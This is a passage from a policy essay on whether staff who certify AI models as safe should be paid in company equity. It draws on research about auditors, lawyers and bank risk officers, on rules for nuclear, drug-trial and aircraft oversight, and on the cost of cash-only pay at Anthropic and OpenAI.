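External auditors appear to worry about such pay anyway. They charge higher fees when a company ties its internal auditors' pay to company performance, especially through stock or options. This may be because they trust the internal auditors' work less and do more checking themselves. If so, experienced auditors expect equity to make their colleagues' work less reliable, but they could be wrong.

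A financial stake may distort an officer's judgment less if the officer cares strongly about the work. *Counteracting the Directional Influence of Incentives on Auditor Judgment*, a doctoral dissertation from Emory University, reports an experiment in which reminding auditors of what they valued in their work appeared to offset some of the harm from incentives to reach a particular answer. Many people join AI safety teams because they worry about catastrophe, so their motives may already give them some protection. Relying on that protection would still be risky for a decision that could affect millions of people outside the company.

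### Disclosing the conflict

A company that wants to keep paying its safety officers in equity could instead publicly disclose how much they own, so that the board, the trustees and the public can take it into account. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure with about 150 students. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested each jar's value to estimators, who had seen it only briefly from a distance. The experimenters paid some advisers when the estimator's answer was accurate and others when it was high. In one group, the estimators knew that their adviser earned more from a high estimate.

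| What the adviser earned money for | Adviser's average suggestion | Other students' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16 | $14 |
| A high estimate, without disclosure | $20 | $17 |
| A high estimate, with disclosure | $24 | $18 |

Disclosing the conflict made the advice about $4 higher. Students who knew of the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and their estimates ended up slightly higher than those of students who had been told nothing. A follow-up paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), examined two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosure. They may be trying to offset the discount they expect, or they may feel that a warning has given them moral permission to look after themselves.

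Other experiments have had mixed results on whether disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) reviewed them in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and argued that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A risk report rarely makes anything that clear. Anthropic's trustees know that its founders own a great deal of stock, but they can't tell from this how far to discount a founder's conclusion that a model is safe. They could discount it not at all, by half or entirely, and each choice would lead to a different decision.

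Advisers who depend on their reputation may behave better than students who give advice once. In another experiment with coin jars, Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, found that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, but may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. A board deals with the same safety officer repeatedly, so an officer caught exaggerating could lose the board's trust. But the board has no competing officer to turn to, and might take years to discover that a reassuring report was wrong.

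Disclosure could still help a board choose who makes a decision. If two equally qualified people can sign a risk report and the board knows that only one of them owns stock, it can choose the other. It then does not have to work out how much to discount the stockholder's judgment.

### General counsel

A company's general counsel, its most senior lawyer, is in some ways a good comparison for a safety officer. Both are insiders who must sometimes stop colleagues from doing something profitable, and both are often senior executives with equity. Morse, Wang and Wu's *Executive Gatekeepers* (2015) studied lawyers in such posts at large listed American companies between 1994 and 2012.

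In one study, a company's yearly chance of facing a shareholder lawsuit for securities fraud fell from about 6% to 4% after it hired an executive general counsel. The researchers then examined whether the lawyer's equity reduced this benefit. They measured the stake by how much the lawyer's wealth changed when the share price moved by 1%, which averaged about $55,000.

Lawyers with large stakes may work at unusual companies, so the researchers compared newly hired general counsel who came from law firms with those who came from posts inside other companies. They assumed that the lawyers from law firms would at first keep behaving like independent lawyers, whatever equity they received. If equity weakens oversight, it should therefore do so mainly among those from other companies.

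Across 283 hires, an increase of about $53,000 in the stake was associated with a rise of 1.4 percentage points in the chance of a fraud lawsuit, which offset about two-thirds of the benefit of hiring the lawyer. In a stricter version of the analysis, the lost share of the benefit was about 90%. The effect on a statistical score for undetected accounting fraud was much smaller, at about 1% of the score. The main result also depends on the assumption about law firms. If companies that recruit from other companies differ in some way that affects how equity works, the comparison could be misleading.

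Morse and colleagues did not find a reliable effect on regulatory compliance, measured by enforcement actions and insider trading profits. Lawyers may be more careful in these areas because they could be held personally liable. A threshold call is more like the general monitoring that equity appeared to weaken, since it often requires judgment and the safety officer may face no personal penalty for getting it wrong. A law that made officers personally liable for careless assessments might therefore reduce the influence of their equity, though it could also make them too cautious.

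The researchers think that lawyers with more equity spend less time watching for misconduct and more time on projects that could raise the share price, which would not require any self-deception. In support, they found that research and development spending rose with the lawyer's stake. The same could happen at Anthropic, where Kaplan is both the RSO and the chief science officer. Even if he read every test result without bias, equity would give him a reason to spend an extra afternoon on the next model rather than on a risk report. Paying him in cash would weaken this incentive, and giving the safety job to someone with no other duties would remove the competing demands on the officer's time.

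Hopkins, Maydew and Venkatachalam (2015) found that highly paid general counsel may tolerate moderately aggressive accounting but still restrain violations of accounting rules and securities law. They suspected that pay, especially in equity, explained this, but Morse and colleagues say the 2015 study did not formally test it.

*The Role of General Counsels in the Implementation of Changes in Accounting Estimates* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026), the newest study, looks at companies that are just short of a target. It covers 84,638 quarterly results from American companies between 2006 and 2022. An accounting estimate is a judgment about something uncertain, such as how long a machine will last. A company that decides its machines will last longer can legally report higher profits this year.

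Companies with a general counsel among their five best-paid executives did not change their accounting estimates significantly more often than others overall, but they were more likely to make a change that raised profits when profits were about to fall just short of analysts' forecasts. The changes also made their profits a poorer guide to future cash flows, which suggests that many did not really improve the estimates. The pattern was weaker at companies with a strong culture of integrity, more analysts following them, or an auditor who specialised in their industry.

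A similar bias in AI safety might appear only in decisions about models close to a threshold. An officer could judge 90 clearly safe models and five clearly dangerous ones correctly, but be too lenient with the five in between. An audit of all 100 decisions would still show a very good record. However, Yu and colleagues studied whether a well-paid lawyer was present, not how much stock the lawyer owned, so their results are better evidence about seniority and judgment than about equity.

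However, some evidence suggests that a senior insider can restrain colleagues, at least when the job comes with a clear power to refuse. Companies with an influential general counsel reveal bad news sooner and make more conservative accounting choices, according to research summarised by Maryland Smith Research (2022). Yu and colleagues also cite a study in which insiders made smaller profits from trading their company's shares when the general counsel had to approve the trades.

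### Bank chief risk officers

Banks employ chief risk officers to keep traders and executives from taking dangerous risks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 large American banking groups from 1995 to 2010 and built an index of how strong each bank's risk management was. The index covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether the officer was an executive and among the five best-paid people, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

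Banks with stronger risk management were safer. The researchers measured a bank's risk by the average fall in its shares on its worst 5% of trading days, which was 4.7% across the sample. When they tracked the same banks over time, a typical improvement in the risk management index was associated with an average fall about 13% smaller, or roughly 4.1%. Banks that scored well on the index before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

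The evidence that paying a risk officer more makes a bank safer is weak. When the researchers looked at relative pay separately, banks with better-paid risk officers tended to have lower risk, but there was no significant link between pay and risk within the same bank over time. The officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of the observations. For the rest, public filings did not give the officer's pay, so the researchers estimated it from what other executives earned.

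The measure of the risk officer's pay also left out stock and options, so the study cannot show whether equity makes a risk officer more lenient. It used pay as a sign of the officer's importance, and the results suggest that importance matters together with an active, experienced board. This partly answers Greenblatt's worry that staff without equity would have less standing among their colleagues. An AI company could make its safety officer a senior executive with a large cash salary and direct access to the board.

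Who sets the salary may matter. In research on heads of internal audit, companies had better financial reporting when the board's audit committee approved the head's pay, and the benefit disappeared when the chief executive was involved. A safety officer whose cash salary depends on the chief executive still has a financial reason to please them. The board, or at Anthropic the trustees, could approve the salary instead.

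In their bank study, Ellul and Yerramilli also found no relationship between a bank's risk and how strongly its chief executive's pay depended on the share price. Critics of equity pay might have expected one, but a chief executive has many duties besides judging danger, and the bank's other controls may have limited any effect.

### Small holdings and founders' fortunes

The studies do not settle how bias changes with the size of a stake. If it grows in proportion, an officer who sells half of their stock halves the bias, but if even a small stake is enough to make people want one answer, selling half may achieve very little.

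The size of the potential gain seems to affect whether some people lie deliberately, but not others. Balafoutas and colleagues describe an experiment in which about a third of participants always told the truth, 28% did whatever earned them most, and 23% lied when the gain was large but not when it was small. A company that kept stakes small might influence this last group, but would make little difference to the others.

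Unnoticed bias may depend less on the size of the stake. The agents in the valuation experiment were badly biased even though they were paid a fixed fee of $9, so their role alone was enough to bias them. If the same is true of safety officers, reducing an officer's equity from $3 million to $300,000 would leave much of the bias in place, and moving the decision outside the company would reduce it more.

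The study of general counsel found that bigger stakes did more harm, but the lawyers' stakes were small by the standards of AI companies. At Anthropic's offer price, the average employee's holding was about eight times as sensitive to the share price as the average lawyer's wealth, and a founder's $10 billion would be about 1,800 times as sensitive. Nobody can work out such a founder's bias by extrapolating from the lawyers' much smaller stakes, because bias might keep rising with the size of the stake or level off once people have more than they could ever spend.

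The sensible response to these uncertainties depends on who holds the stake. No study suggests that 100 Anthropic shares would sway a careful outside reviewer, but a ban is still reasonable because the shares are so easy to sell. For an evaluator with $3 million at stake, moving to cash pay is a sensible precaution if the company can afford it. A founder who sold only part of a very large stake might stay as biased as before, which strengthens the case for having someone else certify the risk assessment.

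### A test on past AI evaluations

An AI company could measure how equity affects its own evaluations instead of relying on studies of lawyers and accountants. It could take 40 past test results that were close to a threshold and remove the model's name, the date and the original verdict. People with and without equity would then re-score each result as below the threshold, above it, or too uncertain to call without more tests. The last option matters because bias may appear mainly as stopping tests too early.

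In the experiment with Big Four auditors, approval rates varied so much from person to person that the test would need about 115 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of eight percentage points. Much of this variation arose because each auditor judged only five cases. If each person judged 40 cases, and the underlying differences between people were similar, about 35 in each group should be enough.

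Employees have loyalties, friends and careers at the company as well as equity, so comparing them with outsiders would not isolate the effect of equity. The company could isolate it with a second experiment on 70 outside specialists who have no other connection to the company. It would pay each of them $20,000, giving a randomly chosen half cash and the other half shares that they had to keep for a year. A 5% fall in the share price would cost each shareholder $1,000. The company would have to use results from models it had already released, to avoid giving the specialists secret information about shares they owned. It could also promise to retest any model that most of them considered dangerous, so that their scores had consequences.

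If the specialists with shares were more lenient than those with cash, the case for cash pay would be much stronger. If the two groups gave the same scores but employees were more lenient than both, the cause would more likely be loyalty or career concerns, and there would be a better case for moving the decision to outsiders. If all three groups agreed, defenders of equity would have their first good evidence from AI evaluations. Even then, testing people with $20,000 stakes could not show how someone with $40 million at stake behaves.

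Another drawback of past evaluations is that nobody may know the right answer. A lenient evaluator could be biased, or could be correct that a model was safe. The researchers could therefore add some invented results, deciding beforehand whether the model really helped the novices or the difference was due to chance. They could then count each group's missed dangers and false alarms separately. This would also test whether equity discourages mainly false alarms, as Greenblatt assumes in arguing for it.

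## How banks, auditors and safety regulators handle the same conflict

Banks, auditors, nuclear regulators, drug companies and aircraft makers rely on people whose honest verdict can cost a company a lot of money. Most of these fields have rules about what these people may own or who may set their pay, and some of the rules are decades old.

| Who does the checking | May they own shares in the company? | Who pays them? | Who makes the final decision? |
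|---|---|---|---|
| Senior risk officers at a bank | Yes, and the law often makes them take some | The bank | The bank |
| Outside auditors | No | The company they audit | The auditors, on their own opinion |
| US nuclear regulators | No, for many posts | The government, mostly from fees on the industry | The regulator |
| Committees that monitor drug trials | Normally no | The drug company | The drug company, on the committee's advice |
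| Aircraft makers' certification staff | Yes | The aircraft maker | The staff, on the regulator's behalf |

### Banks

A bank's risk officers can refuse a large loan or block a new product, much as a safety officer can hold back a model. The EU's Capital Requirements Directive regulates their pay. Its article on *Remuneration policies* requires banks to keep control staff independent of the business units they oversee, and to pay them for meeting the goals of their own function, regardless of how those units perform. The board's remuneration committee must directly oversee the pay of the most senior risk and compliance officers.

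Suppose a trading desk wants to sell a risky new product. Under these rules, the bonus of the risk officer who reviews the product should not depend on the desk's profits, and the head of the desk should have no power over the officer's salary. This makes it harder for the desk to use pay to pressure the officer.

But the same law makes senior control staff take part of their pay in their own bank's securities. *Directive 2013/36/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) counts managers of control functions among the staff whose work materially affects the bank's risk. Article 94 requires at least half of any variable pay for these staff to consist of a balance of shares or share-linked instruments and, where possible, certain kinds of bank debt. The bank must also defer at least 40% of variable pay, usually for four to five years, and staff must promise not to hedge against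 a fall in its value. Smaller banks are exempt, as are staff whose variable pay is at most €50,000 and at most a third of their total pay.

The EU rule therefore separates the risk officer's pay from the trading desk but not from the bank. An AI company could adopt the rule in full and still give its safety officers equity, as long as the heads of research and product had no say over the officers' pay.

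The stakes are much smaller at a bank, though. The directive limits variable pay to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agree, and EU supervisors expect control staff to receive mostly fixed pay. A chief risk officer with €800,000 of fixed pay and €400,000 of variable pay would have to receive at least €200,000 of the variable pay in shares or similar instruments. If the bank paid that minimum entirely in shares and the officer still held four years' worth, a 5% fall in the share price would cost the officer €40,000, or about 3% of a year's pay. An Anthropic employee with the average holding would lose about $2.2 million if Anthropic's share price fell by the same percentage.

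Bank regulators want senior staff to hold these instruments because a bad loan can look profitable for years. A risk officer who has to wait five years for the money has a reason to care whether the borrower repays. This reasoning works less well for AI, where a dangerous model could mostly harm people who own no shares in the company.

The debt instruments are a better model for AI companies than the shares. The debt can lose its value if the bank runs short of capital, but its holders gain little when the bank grows. An AI company could promise a safety officer a fixed sum, payable in five years and forfeited for serious negligence. The officer would gain nothing from a higher share price. But an officer who had made a mistake would have a financial reason to hide it, so somebody else would need to investigate.

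After leaving the EU, the UK kept most of these rules but dropped the limit on variable pay. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises British banks. The *Remuneration* section of its rulebook still requires senior control staff to take at least half of their variable pay in shares or other instruments, unless they fall below certain thresholds. Banks must pay control staff well enough to attract qualified people, and must not give non-executive directors any variable pay for serving on the board.

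British supervisors treat the same equity differently when its owner takes a public job. Guidance in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Remuneration* (2025) recognises that a former banker who still has a claim on a bank's equity could have a conflict of interest while working on financial policy or regulation for a public body. The bank may ask to convert the unvested shares into other instruments or, in wholly exceptional cases, into a claim on cash. The bank must pay the cash no earlier than it would have delivered the shares, and must still be able to reduce or reclaim it for misconduct.

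Like a bank's risk officer, a safety officer works for a company, but makes threshold decisions to protect the public. The rule for public officials seems more suitable for that part of the job. As the PRA's conditions show, an AI company could convert an officer's unvested grants into cash and pay it out on the original vesting dates instead of all at once.

It is hard to tell how much the pay rule has achieved. In the American study of bank holding companies, banks with stronger risk management had lower risk, but the study did not test this rule. Risk officers can also fail for reasons largely unrelated to pay. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 when a client, the investment firm Archegos, defaulted. A law firm that investigated for the bank found that both business and risk staff had seen repeated warning signs and had not acted decisively. Paying risk staff separately from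 traders removes one reason to stay quiet, but it does not give them the confidence or authority to act.

### Auditors

The strictest of these ownership rules applies to the outside accountants who audit listed American companies. Under Rule 2-01 in *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an accountant is not independent if the firm, certain of its people or their immediate families have any direct investment in the client, even a single share.

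The rule applies to many people besides those who examine the accounts. The SEC's definitions (2021) cover the audit team, everyone who supervises the audit up to the firm's chief executive, and anyone who evaluates the lead partner or recommends that partner's pay. They also cover the other partners in the lead partner's office, and partners and managers who do ten or more hours of other work for the client. Immediate family means a spouse or equivalent and any dependants.

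The exceptions are narrow. An auditor may own a small part of a diversified fund that invests in the client. Someone who inherits the client's shares has up to 30 days to sell them after learning of the inheritance and gaining the right to sell. If a relative receives the client's shares through an employer's pay scheme, the rule makes allowances only for auditors less closely connected to the audit, such as a partner in the same office who does not work on it, and not for the audit team or its supervisors.

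If Anthropic applied this rule to its own risk reports, the RSO, the chief executive and the experts who draft the reports would all have to give up their stock, as would their spouses. Anthropic already applies a similar rule to outside reviewers.

The SEC bans even tiny holdings partly because investors need to trust the accounts. In a 2020 rule change, the SEC quoted the Supreme Court's view that accurate accounts are not enough, because "the public must also perceive them as being accurate". On this reasoning, an AI company need not wait for proof that equity has distorted an assessment before it bans equity. An employee may be right that stock hardly affects their judgment, but outsiders cannot check this, and a published risk report is meant to reassure them.

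A ban does not ensure that people comply. In January 2000 an investigation at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers found more than 8,000 breaches of the independence rules, and almost half of the firm's partners had admitted to at least one. Most concerned investments. Many partners may have lost track of what they owned and which companies the firm audited, which is easy at a firm with thousands of clients.

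Later that year, the SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* updated the rules on investments by auditors and their relatives. It narrowed the ban on owning shares in audit clients to people close to the audit. Previously, a partner in Chicago could break the ban by owning shares in a client of the firm's Miami office. The largest audit firms now need automated systems that track the investments of partners and managers. Tracking would be much easier for an AI company, which would have perhaps a few dozen people to check and only a few companies whose shares they could not own.

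The rule still allows the company under audit to pay its auditor, and the SEC's ban on business relationships with clients exempts professional services. Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge debts, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, about half of it for work other than the audit. Those fees gave Andersen's partners a reason to keep Enron happy even if they owned no Enron shares.

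American regulators have since reduced this pressure but not removed it. A committee of outside directors, rather than the chief executive, hires the auditor. The fee cannot depend on what the auditor finds, and the lead partner must hand over after five years. The SEC bars audit partners from earning bonuses for selling the client other services, but lets their firm reward them for winning the audit itself. An audit firm also loses its independence if a member of the audit team takes a senior financial reporting job at the client too soon, usually within about a year. A waiting period for Anthropic's trustees would work the same way.

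### Nuclear regulators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects the country's nuclear power plants and can order them to shut down. It bars its commissioners, staff in posts it designates, and their spouses and minor children from owning securities of companies on a list it publishes at least once a year. The list includes owners of nuclear plants, companies that design or build reactors, and their parent companies.

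Federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on a matter that would affect their own finances, unless an exemption applies. Many agencies rely mainly on this law, so an official may own shares in a company but has to stay out of decisions about it. That works if the official rarely deals with the company. But an NRC inspector who owned shares in a large nuclear operator might have to avoid much of the job, and a Responsible Scaling Officer with Anthropic stock would have to avoid nearly all of theirs. A list of securities that officials may not own prevents these conflicts before any decision comes up.

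Recusal also lets officials keep many investments that appear to conflict with their duties. In October 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than 2,600 US government officials had disclosed investments in companies that were lobbying their agencies at the time. Most of these holdings were legal.

Selling shares to comply with a ban can produce a large tax bill, and the US government has a sensible way to defer it. Before the sale, an official can ask the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate of divestiture. If the official then puts the proceeds into US government debt or diversified funds within 60 days, no capital gains tax is due until they sell the new investments. The official therefore does not lose a large part of their savings on taking the job.

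If the evaluator's $2 million of vested stock originally cost $200,000, selling it could produce a federal capital gains tax bill of up to about $430,000. If the evaluator left Anthropic for a government body that tests AI models and had to sell the stock, a certificate could defer this bill. An evaluator who stayed at Anthropic and sold the stock to become a disinterested safety officer would have to pay it, because only federal officials and judges and their close families can get the deferral. Congress could extend it to safety officers at AI companies who must sell their stock to do their jobs.

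Nuclear companies pay most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) budget through fees. This is less worrying than the fee a company pays its auditor, because a plant owner who dislikes the NRC's decisions cannot hire another regulator.

Regulators who own no shares in a company can still give too much weight to its finances. In autumn 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year because they suspected dangerous cracks in parts that passed through the reactor's lid. The owner wanted to wait until a planned shutdown in the spring, and the NRC agreed to let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water.

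The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had decided to wait largely to reduce the owner's financial losses. The NRC's chairman rejected this and defended the decision on safety grounds. If the inspector general was right, the staff protected the owner's money even though they had none of their own at stake. An AI safety officer paid in cash could do the same, especially if the chief executive kept explaining what a delay would cost.

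### Clinical trials

A drug company that tests a new medicine on thousands of patients usually appoints an outside data monitoring committee, made up mostly of doctors and statisticians. During the trial, the committee periodically reviews how the two groups compare, which the company and the doctors treating the patients normally don't know. It can recommend that the company continue, change or stop the trial.

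Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises companies not to appoint people with serious conflicts of interest to a clinical trial's data monitoring committee. Such conflicts include investments whose value the trial could affect. The company chooses the committee's members and pays them for their time. It also makes the final decision on whether to stop the trial, though an ethics board or the FDA can stop it too. American law requires these committees only for certain emergency research, but companies commonly use them when a trial could show that a drug causes or prevents deaths.

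The committee monitoring the trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib showed how well this can work. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on the drug, and on 30 November 2006 its chief executive told investors it could be one of the most important medicines of its generation. Two days later the committee reported that 82 patients taking torcetrapib with a standard drug had died, compared with 51 taking the standard drug alone. It recommended stopping the trial of about 15,000 people, and Pfizer abandoned the drug the same day. Pfizer's shares fell by about 11% when the market reopened, but the committee's members had no financial stake in the share price.

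Pfizer could have ignored the advice, but that would have been very hard to defend to patients, regulators and courts. The committee had also set a statistical limit for deaths in advance, and the results had crossed it. The members therefore did not have to decide how much evidence was enough after learning which answer the company would prefer. An AI company could similarly decide, before testing starts, how much a model would have to improve novices' performance to count as dangerous.

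In late 1999, the committee monitoring Merck's trial of the painkiller Vioxx saw that 79 of about 4,000 patients on Vioxx had died or suffered serious heart problems, compared with 41 of about 4,000 on an older painkiller. The committee let the trial continue. The older drug might have been protecting the heart, which would have made Vioxx look dangerous by comparison, and the trial had no placebo group to settle the question. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after another trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

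National Public Radio later reported that the household of the committee's chair had owned about $73,000 of Merck stock, and that the chair had agreed to do paid consulting for Merck around the end of the trial. Nobody has shown that either affected the committee's judgment, and other experts also believed the explanation about the older drug. But the results were ambiguous, and that explanation also suited stockholders. The stock made the committee's decision harder to trust, even if the committee was honest.

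A monitoring committee for AI models could see test results at the same time as the company's executives and recommend a delay. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is similar but has more power, because it can block a release. But drug trials have a big advantage, because they produce a running count of deaths and illnesses. An AI monitoring committee usually has to infer from tests how much harm a model might do after its release. It would therefore need some control over which tests the company runs, as well as access to the results.

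### Aircraft certification

Aviation offers a warning against leaving safety decisions to a company's own staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design, but it has too few engineers to check everything itself, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this authority, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Boeing paid these employees, and they could own its stock.

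Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software that pushed the nose down. A committee of the US House of Representatives investigated how the aircraft had gained approval and published its findings in September 2020.

Boeing had a strong financial interest in persuading the FAA that the MAX was similar to earlier 737s. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. The committee found that Boeing employees had discussed playing down the new software because describing it as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. A Boeing employee who was supposed to represent the FAA agreed with this approach.

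In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents with this authority said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey had no question about whether the pressure came from managers, deadlines or the employees' own wish to see the aircraft succeed. It is therefore weak evidence about the effect of stock, but much stronger evidence that employees find it hard to represent the public when their managers want a project finished.

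Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each employee whom a large manufacturer chooses for certification work and give them an adviser at the agency. A supervisor who interferes with their decisions may have to pay a penalty. The law also treats other duties that conflict with an employee's certification work as interference. By that standard, Anthropic could not easily give the RSO's job to its chief science officer.

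The reform did not move these employees off Boeing's payroll or make them sell its stock. In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's new structure gave managers fewer chances to interfere or retaliate, but that they could still do so through salaries and the rankings that decided whom to lay off first. EU pay rules forbid banks from letting traders set the salary of the risk officer who checks them.

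In 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX jets. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing issue them again, in alternating weeks with FAA staff. If both groups inspect similar aircraft, the FAA can compare how many faults each finds. AI companies could similarly have employees and outsiders take turns assessing models, then check whether one group is consistently more lenient.

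Defenders of self-certification argue that Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than any regulator could, and that flying remained very safe for decades under similar systems. AI companies could make an even stronger version of this argument, since few outsiders understand the newest models. But an engineer can contribute that knowledge without making the final decision. Under an older system, the FAA itself appointed and supervised the Boeing engineers who worked on its behalf.

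### What AI rules require on pay

None of the main laws on frontier AI bans safety staff from owning equity. The EU comes closest to dealing with the problem in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the companies that signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta announced that it would not sign, according to an analysis by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

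The most relevant commitment, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is to what it calls a healthy risk culture. Developers promise to take appropriate measures so that staff who manage severe risks approach them in a balanced way. One example of a healthy culture is "setting incentives and affording sufficient independence" to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments. The chapter does not mention equity, salaries or bonuses. A company could argue that equity is a good incentive because it makes staff care about the company's long-term future, and the chapter gives a regulator little basis for disagreeing.

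The code has firmer rules about which roles an executive can combine. A developer can satisfy its commitment on responsibilities by, among other things, making at least one executive responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management. That executive must not also run activities that create the risk, such as research or product development, though the rule is looser for small companies. The executives who run those activities remain responsible for managing the resulting risks.

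Like the EU's approach to banks, this arrangement separates the checker from the business unit but lets both own stock in the company. Kaplan could hardly be Anthropic's monitoring executive under it if he also runs the company's research, though Anthropic could give that role to someone else and keep him as RSO. The new executive could own $40 million of Anthropic stock without breaking the rule.

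The code's rules for outsiders are stricter. It defines an independent external person as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and calls for suitable policies on conflicts of interest. An evaluator who earned most of their income from Anthropic would fail this test. A wealthy professor with a few Anthropic shares might pass, since the professor does not depend on the money. The SEC's rule avoids this uncertainty by banning any direct investment.

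Developers also choose their own limits on acceptable risk, as CSET noted, although they must set them before they assess a model. Setting limits in advance helps in the same way as the limit on deaths in the torcetrapib trial, but it helps less if people with equity choose a lenient limit.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the internal governance that ensures staff follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Both laws cover what companies disclose and report, but neither regulates how companies pay the people who decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. California also protects employees who report serious dangers, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. In all three states, a safety officer can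 still approve a model while owning stock in its developer.

SB 53 could still make a voluntary pay rule harder to ignore. A large developer that breaks its published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If Anthropic wrote into its framework that the RSO must own no Anthropic stock, California's attorney general could sue the company for appointing someone who did. Anthropic could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and explain why.

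## What cash-only pay would cost in money and recruits

No government requires AI companies to pay safety officers in cash, so a company would have to choose the rule and bear its cost. Estimates of that cost differ enormously, mostly because people have different rules in mind. In his reply to Scholl, Carlsmith separated four policies:

- Nobody at the company holds equity, and everyone receives cash instead.
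- Only safety staff receive cash, and their total pay stays comparable with that of other staff.
- The company pays safety staff much less than their colleagues.
- The company changes nothing, but people expect safety staff to turn down their equity voluntarily, which means a very large pay cut.

Carlsmith understood Scholl to be proposing that companies pay safety staff cash equal in value to the equity they would otherwise get. Objections about expense apply mostly to paying all staff in cash, and objections about driving away good researchers apply mostly to cutting pay, so someone can accept both and still support Scholl's proposal.

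The policies would differ widely in cost at OpenAI. The company's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee across about 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Fortune (2026). The table assumes that 30 of those employees are safety officers with average equity.

| Policy | Effect on one safety officer each year | Extra cash the company needs each year |
|---|---|---|
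| Cash for everyone | $1.5 million of equity becomes $1.5 million of cash | $6 billion |
| Equal-value cash for safety officers | $1.5 million of equity becomes $1.5 million of cash | $45 million |
| Lower pay for safety officers | Loses $1.5 million | None |
| Informal pressure to refuse equity | Loses $1.5 million if they give in | None |

Lower pay needs no extra cash, but Carlsmith worried that it would put off strong AI researchers. He thought many of them were somewhat interested in safety and also cared about money, so if safety work paid much less, they would have a reason to spend their careers making models more capable instead.

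Another drawback of informal pressure is that the officers most likely to give up their equity are the conscientious ones who care least about money, and their equity was the least likely to sway their judgment. Officers more motivated by money would keep theirs.

### The annual bill

A reader of Scholl's 2024 post objected that AI companies could not easily afford to replace equity with cash. The reader estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so replacing the equity of 1,000 people would take about $600 million a year. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that only a small fraction of staff work on evaluations. The reader agreed and said they had lost track of Scholl's proposal. Another participant thought OpenAI could almost certainly have raised the $600 million, even though it was reportedly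 losing $5 billion a year.

Pay has risen a great deal since then. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculated from the company's amended prospectus that an average employee cost it $106,920 a month, or about $1.28 million a year. Equity made up $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.7 billion, according to the Chinese technology site DoNews, relaying a Business Insider report. At that rate, equity comes to about $830,000 a year for each of 5,300 employees.

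Replacing the equity of 30 average employees would therefore cost about $25 million a year at Anthropic and $45 million at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is about 0.6% of the roughly $7 billion the company spent buying shares from current and former staff in August 2026.

The Anthropic figure is probably too low. Accountants value a share grant on the day the company makes it and spread that value over the vesting period, so grants from 2024 still count at 2024 prices. If some shares vest only once the company has listed, the accounts normally show no expense for them until then. To match what a new recruit could get today, a company would have to use the current value of new grants.

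Senior safety posts also pay more than the average. In December 2025, OpenAI offered $555,000 a year plus equity for a Head of Preparedness, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*. This was probably a safety officer's post, since the job was to lead a small team, guide the interpretation of test results and make sure those results informed launch decisions, according to OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* listing.

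If the equity had been worth only the company average of $1.5 million a year, it would have made up 73% of the pay, and matching the total in cash would have taken a salary of about $2.1 million. If the equity was instead worth $5 million a year and all 30 officers were on the same terms, replacing it would take $150 million a year, only about 2% of what OpenAI spent on the August buyback.

In the same listing, OpenAI reserved the right to change even the base salary in response to "team or company results". A company that adopted cash-only pay would have to remove such terms, or the officer's salary could still depend on a launch.

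A few researchers would cost far more to pay in cash. Kabir mentions one whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. If the package was spread over four years, replacing it would take $250 million a year, more than five times the bill for all 30 officers. Giving threshold decisions to somebody else would be much cheaper.

### Cash for the whole company

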